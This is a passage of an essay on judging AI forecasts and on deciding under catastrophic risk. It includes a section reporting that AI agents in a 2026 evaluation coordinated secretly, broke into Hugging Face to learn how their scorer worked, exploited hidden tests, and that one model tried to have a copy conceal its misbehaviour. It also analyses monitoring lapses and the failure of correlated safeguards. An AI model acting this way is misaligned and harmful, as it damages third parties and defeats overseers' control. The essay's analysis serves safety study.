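### Sceptics

Sceptics' predictions should be judged by the same standard. In January 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would not arrive that year. Elon Musk had wrongly predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus was right, but most researchers agreed with him, so he took little risk. If the outcome had a probability of 0.95 given background knowledge, Popper's severity formula gives his success a score of only 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03.

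Marcus also predicted that AI agents would remain far from reliable in 2025, except possibly in very narrow uses. This was a bolder claim. By the end of the year, the best model on METR's tasks completed about half of those that take people five hours. Marcus didn't say how often an agent may fail before it stops being reliable, so this result can be read as supporting his prediction or as contradicting it.

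*METR Time Horizons*, a response to METR's January report, made a more useful prediction, with a deadline, a reason and a measurable outcome. It said growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, the rate the post gave. It could still come by the end of 2027.

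Some other sceptics expected AI to do much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement. METR's November update included both kinds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. He and Narayanan had argued in 2025 that exam-style benchmarks are a poor guide to professional work, so his response wasn't only hindsight. But they hadn't said how large the gap would be or how long it would last, so they earn only a little credit.

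### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

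Two old ideas in AI safety led people to expect something like this. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to learn about its scorer fits both descriptions.

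Neither theory predicted when this would happen, or that hundreds of agents would cooperate. By July the general pattern was already background knowledge. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had described the model building exploits into its submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. OpenAI had also told METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The breach therefore corroborates the theory of reward hacking, but less than if it had come without warning in 2016.

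The breach refutes the claim that these agents would stay within the limits of their evaluation, and the more general claim that AI systems attack only the targets people give them. It is less clear whether it counts against any broader view of AI. Someone who sees AI as ordinary software can still call the breach an engineering failure, since OpenAI gave agents hacking tasks and failed to contain them. Nor does the breach support the theory that today's systems are already hiding hostile aims until they can win, because a system with that plan would have good reason to avoid a conspicuous attack on a well-known company.

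The breach was a harder test of METR's reassurance in June. METR took the discovery of Sol's misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, and mentioned the company's extensive monitoring of the AI it used internally. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR's reassurance was about tendencies, not how quickly OpenAI would catch a particular attack, but OpenAI was not monitoring its agents well if it linked them to the break-in only after the victim had disclosed it.

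OpenAI then built a new test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Since OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, passing it is weaker evidence than passing someone else's test. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, however, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks far more often than Sol.

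### From capability to catastrophe

People who predicted rapid progress have mostly done better than people who predicted slow progress. Some of them also predict a catastrophe, but that prediction shouldn't get credit for the success of their forecasts about progress, because time horizons measure only how capable AI systems are, not what powerful systems will do or whether people can stop them.

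Suppose three forecasters give the following invented probabilities, and then powerful AI arrives.

| Forecaster | Powerful AI by 2035 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe, before | Catastrophe, after it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Clara | 2% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

Anna and Ben predicted the arrival equally well, so it can't settle their disagreement about catastrophe. Clara has to give up her low estimate, because it depended on slow progress. Rapid progress therefore counts against some reassuring forecasts but is irrelevant to others.

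The participants in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. The experts did better on the capability questions, but this makes their extinction estimate more credible only to the extent that the gap between the two estimates came from disagreement about the speed of progress. If the superforecasters' estimate was lower only because they doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone, as Ben does, the Olympiad result gives them no reason to revise that doubt.

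The same gap affects the warnings of November 2026. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. METR's findings at Anthropic, which prompted many people to revise their forecasts, concern the speed of research. They are evidence about how soon dangerous systems might exist, not about whether those systems would try to seize power or succeed.

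The Hugging Face breach is more relevant to that question, because it showed what agents did when they were able to cross a boundary. But both sides can fit it into their view. A pessimist can point out that hundreds of agents ignored their limits and that their developer noticed late. Barnett and colleagues expected a long period in which AI systems sometimes resist control and developers learn from the failures, and they can point out that OpenAI investigated this breach and built a test from it. It would count against their view if breaches of the same kind continued after the repairs, and against the pessimist's if such breaches stopped even as the agents became more capable.

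## How should one decide when the decisive test is rare, slow or catastrophic?

Developers and governments have to decide what to build and release before anyone knows whose view of AI is right. The test that would settle the question sometimes takes too long because the failure is so rare, and is sometimes too dangerous to run.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose testers try a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were *r* or higher, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been at least 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By Mayo's definition, the claim "The failure rate is below *r*" therefore passes with severity 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

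For a severity of 95 per cent, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to support one below one in a million. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one trial fails, testers can still support the claim of one in a thousand, but they need about 4,740 trials in total.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same. Even when all this is true, the number of trials needed can be impractically large. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, equipment that just met this strict limit would still have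 about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

They used Bayes' theorem instead of severity, but got much the same answer. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million must already be almost convinced of that before the test begins.

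Littlewood and Strigini looked for other grounds for such a strong belief and found none that was strong enough:

- Debugging helps less and less, because the faults that show up often are the first to go. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.
- A development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has, by Laplace's rule, about a one in twelve chance of failing next time.
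- Programs that separate teams write for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running several side by side helps less than independence would suggest.
- A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these sources of evidence helps somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. The paper recommends designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

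Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the argument and thought its basic message still held. Some readers believed they had set a numerical limit for all software, but they denied this. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but the main doubt then was whether the simulation and the program that checked the answers could be trusted.

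### Changing systems and hostile users

AI developers are in a similar position. For short tasks, their main obstacle is the assumptions behind the formula rather than the number of trials, because a language model can answer 3 million prompts fairly quickly.

Developers keep changing their systems, but a record of 3 million trials applies only to the version tested, since retraining may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even a small repair to an ordinary program, if done badly, can do unlimited damage to its reliability, and that the only way to become confident in the repaired program seems to be another long run without failures.

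Hostile users make the trials unrepresentative. Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets dangerous instructions out of a model. Testers who pick 3 million prompts at random have about a 74 per cent chance of missing every such prompt, and if they do, they can truthfully report a failure rate below one in a million. If someone then finds a prompt that works and posts it online, the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent for the people who copy it. A single failure rate no longer makes much sense, because the rate depends on who is using the system and what they have read.

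Navaie treats the aviation figure only as an analogy for AI. Aviation engineers can state such a target because they have accident statistics, well-defined kinds of failure and fairly stable conditions, and AI safety researchers have none of these. He takes from aviation the principle that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. This is sensible, but a company can't work out from it how much evidence is enough.

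### The atomic pile and the burning atmosphere

Some tests are too dangerous to run even once. Salmon's paper on rational prediction ends with the example of the first atomic pile, which physicists built under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or whether it would engulf the city and perhaps the whole Earth.

The second possibility was less realistic than Salmon suggested, because the reaction needed uranium and the surrounding buildings weren't made of it. But the pile itself could have run out of control. The physicists were able to approach this danger gradually, starting with piles too small to sustain a reaction. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew out the last control rod a little at a time, comparing the neutron count at each stage with what Fermi had calculated. If his theory had been badly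 wrong, they would probably have noticed while they could still push the rod back in.

A bomb cannot be set off a little at a time. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air, and he took the problem to Hans Bethe and other colleagues. Just before the first bomb test in 1945, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. By then Bethe had calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible.

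For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculation in a 1946 report and, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the losses are always greater than the gains. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction at practically every collision. They still wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work highly desirable.

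Before the explosion, nobody had directly tested the claim that a bomb would leave the atmosphere intact. The physicists deduced it from theories about radiation and atomic nuclei that had already passed many tests. A Popperian can describe this as criticism, since Teller raised an objection to the plan and his colleagues refuted it using the best-tested theories they had. But those theories had been tested under much milder conditions than those inside a nuclear fireball, so the physicists were relying on them to predict an untested case, which is the step Salmon said Popper couldn't justify. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

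Nobody can yet make a comparable deduction about superhuman AI. Physicists knew what makes a fire spread, and the size of a nitrogen nucleus gave them a plausible upper limit for the quantity they couldn't measure. AI researchers have no well-tested theory of which goals a training method will produce, and no upper limit on what a system with bad goals could do. They therefore can't deduce either safety or catastrophe from what they have tested so far.

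### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a good deduction may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really calculated the chance *if its argument is sound*. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

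Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Scientists may make mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when they know that lives depend on the answer. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored what one form of lithium would do in the explosion. The fallout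 killed a Japanese fisherman.

Another of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the chance of disaster below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

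The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

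If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is lower, but only by a tiny amount, whereas it could be much higher. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers a very high estimate. Suppose an argument concludes that superhuman AI is 99 per cent certain to kill everyone. If the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent in that case, the total risk falls to about 80 per cent. The adjustment counts against confident pessimists as well as confident optimists, and it makes little difference to moderate estimates.

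The weakest part of the method is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. This is the catchall again, because it covers everything the experts didn't think of. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate. Without an exact value, they can show that a figure of one in a billion can't be taken at face value, but they can't say what should replace it.

They also suggest ways to make a flaw less likely to matter. Other people can repeat the calculation, one team can attack what another has written, and scientists can add arguments that don't depend on the first. The physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why it wouldn't produce a dangerous black hole. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced charged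 ones that the Earth would have stopped. And if both arguments were wrong, any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would have destroyed dense stars long ago.

### Four rules that can disagree

Popper's rule was to prefer the best-tested theory. This works well for someone choosing whether to leave a building by the lift or by a tenth-storey window. It doesn't help a laboratory that is about to release a system far more capable than any before it, because "Our methods will control this system too" and "They will fail on this system" are both untested at that level of capability.

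Many economists and philosophers would instead tell the laboratory to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe release is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −10,000. The laboratory can also run further tests, which would reduce the total by 5, catch a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time and never fail a safe one.

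| Chance that the system is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Don't release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 84.5 | 0 |
| 2% | −102 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −115 | 0 |

Testing first is better than releasing immediately in every row, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on that. But at a probability of 10 per cent, the laboratory shouldn't release the system even if it passes these tests. The rule gives a clear answer for any given probability, but the laboratory has to estimate that probability some other way.

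A precautionary rule avoids some of this difficulty by putting the burden of proof on one side. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. He compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In the debate about AI, he puts the heavier burden on people who want to dismiss the danger. This asymmetry comes entirely from the stakes and doesn't imply that the pessimists have better evidence.

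Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its boosters. Engineers had argued for hours against launching, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle's 24 successful flights couldn't support the managers' figure. After those flights, the claim that the risk was below one in 100 had a severity of about 0.21, and the claim that it was below one in 100,000 had a severity of about 0.0002.

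Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Testing directly whether the risk is that low would take 30 million trials, and humanity can't go through the arrival of superhuman AI 30 million times. If developers had to meet this limit before going ahead, they therefore couldn't build such systems unless someone found a theory that implied they were safe.

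Critics of precaution ask whether it would forbid everything, since anyone can make up a story in which a harmless act destroys the world, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the two fears cancel out. Price relies on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, and adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply shows that the danger deserves attention, but not what to do about it, because a ban has its own risks, for instance if less careful developers carry on or if the ban delays cures for serious diseases.

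Popper gave different advice about politics. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers make small changes, compare the results with what they expected and correct their mistakes. He contrasted this with attempts to remake a whole society at once, which change so much that nobody can learn which measure had which effect. Small steps suit his philosophy better than his rule about the best-tested theory does, because people can take them without knowing in advance which theory is right, as long as they can detect a mistake and undo it.

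Fermi's team could do both. A company that gives an AI system slightly more freedom each month can too, as long as people can see a failure at one stage and still stop. But the last small step may be unlike the ones before it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a system could behave well until it was able to win, and people could not recover from the first visible failure. Barnett and colleagues expect many recoverable failures before then. So whether Popper's advice is safe depends on whether recoverable failures would come first, which the two sides dispute and no severe test has settled.

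When the rules conflict, it seems best to ask first whether people could recover from a mistake. If they could, they will usually learn more by taking small steps than by arguing about probabilities. If they couldn't, even another small step is a gamble, and precaution is the better starting point. Going ahead then requires a positive argument that the step is safe, such as the physicists' argument that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and not just the lack of a refutation so far.

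### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't base decisions on numbers like those in the first column of the table. They said an estimate can come from past frequencies, a well-tested model or personal judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past frequencies, and nobody has a model like the ones astronomers use for asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events of this kind.

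They are right about what is missing. The size of the disagreement also matters in practice. With the invented stakes in the table, releasing the system immediately is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1 per cent. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38 and 3 per cent, fall on opposite sides of that line. (They were asked about extinction by 2100, not about one release, so this only illustrates the problem.)

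Price had considered a similar objection a year earlier. He said that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who have to choose must work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. AI forecasters are in a somewhat weaker position, though, because the engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on it, whereas nobody has examined a superhuman AI.

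Engineers have had the same argument about software. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 set no numerical limit for software errors, because no method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical systems, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners they respected thought numerical reliability estimates encouraged self-delusion. They replied that the two sides would have to reason about probabilities even to settle which practices gave better assurance. They also saw it as a benefit when a calculation showed few grounds for confidence in a system.

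Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to keep the method while admitting how little is known. In a nuclear power station, assessors trace the sequences of failures that could damage the core and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. This doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways that nobody has traced. They compare an AI system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their assessors therefore place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind it.

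A broad band implies less precision than a figure like 3.7 per cent, and critics can attack an assumption once it is on paper. But a band is still a judgement, and writing it down doesn't test it. A band from 0.1 to 10 per cent would include every row of the table, from a clear case for testing and then releasing to a clear case for not releasing at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended choosing policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Testing before release is such a policy, since it did better than immediate release at every probability in the table. But no option is best in all three rows, so the choice between testing and not releasing depends on the probability. A government that refuses to use any probability still has to make that choice, and if it allows the release, it is acting as if the risk were low.

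### Partial substitutes for the decisive test

Researchers can test safeguards separately when they can't test a whole disaster. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past three safeguards, each of which misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. Testers would need about 300 trials without a miss to support a miss rate below one in 100 for each safeguard, instead of 3 million for the whole system. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that fools all three, at least one in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times the calculated rate. Separate tests would never reveal that the safeguards fail together. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in programs written by separate teams, and it is likely to be worse if all three safeguards use similar language models. Researchers therefore also have to test attacks against the combined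 safeguards.

Near misses are another kind of evidence. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also gives the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Suppose assessors estimate that agents will break out of their test environment once in 10,000 runs, and the agents do so three times in the first 5,000. If the estimate were right, three or more breakouts would happen only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the assessors' estimate for catastrophe also deserves less trust. Near misses also avoid the flaw Tegmark and Bostrom found, because people survive to count them. The count is useful only if someone is looking for near misses, and in the Hugging Face breach the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

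Staged release is the closest thing to Popper's piecemeal engineering. A company lets a small group use a new system, looks for problems and then admits more people. If the first group uses it 100,000 times without a serious failure, the claim that the rate of serious failure is below 3 in 100,000 has a severity of about 95 per cent. At 100 million uses, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 serious failures. The company can accept this if each failure does limited harm and it can withdraw the system. But it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A small trial with trusted users also won't reveal what hostile users will do or what happens when thousands of agents work together.

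The advice to design the surroundings so that nobody needs near-perfect software may be the most useful for AI. A company can't show that an agent will fail less than once in a billion hours, but it can keep the agent away from power grids, weapons and the computers that train its successor. A failure then does less harm, and a feasible amount of testing may be enough, though the agent is also less useful. As an alternative, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned setting less strict reliability requirements for some systems, at least at the start of their working life. They thought this would rightly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and wouldn't depend on claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.
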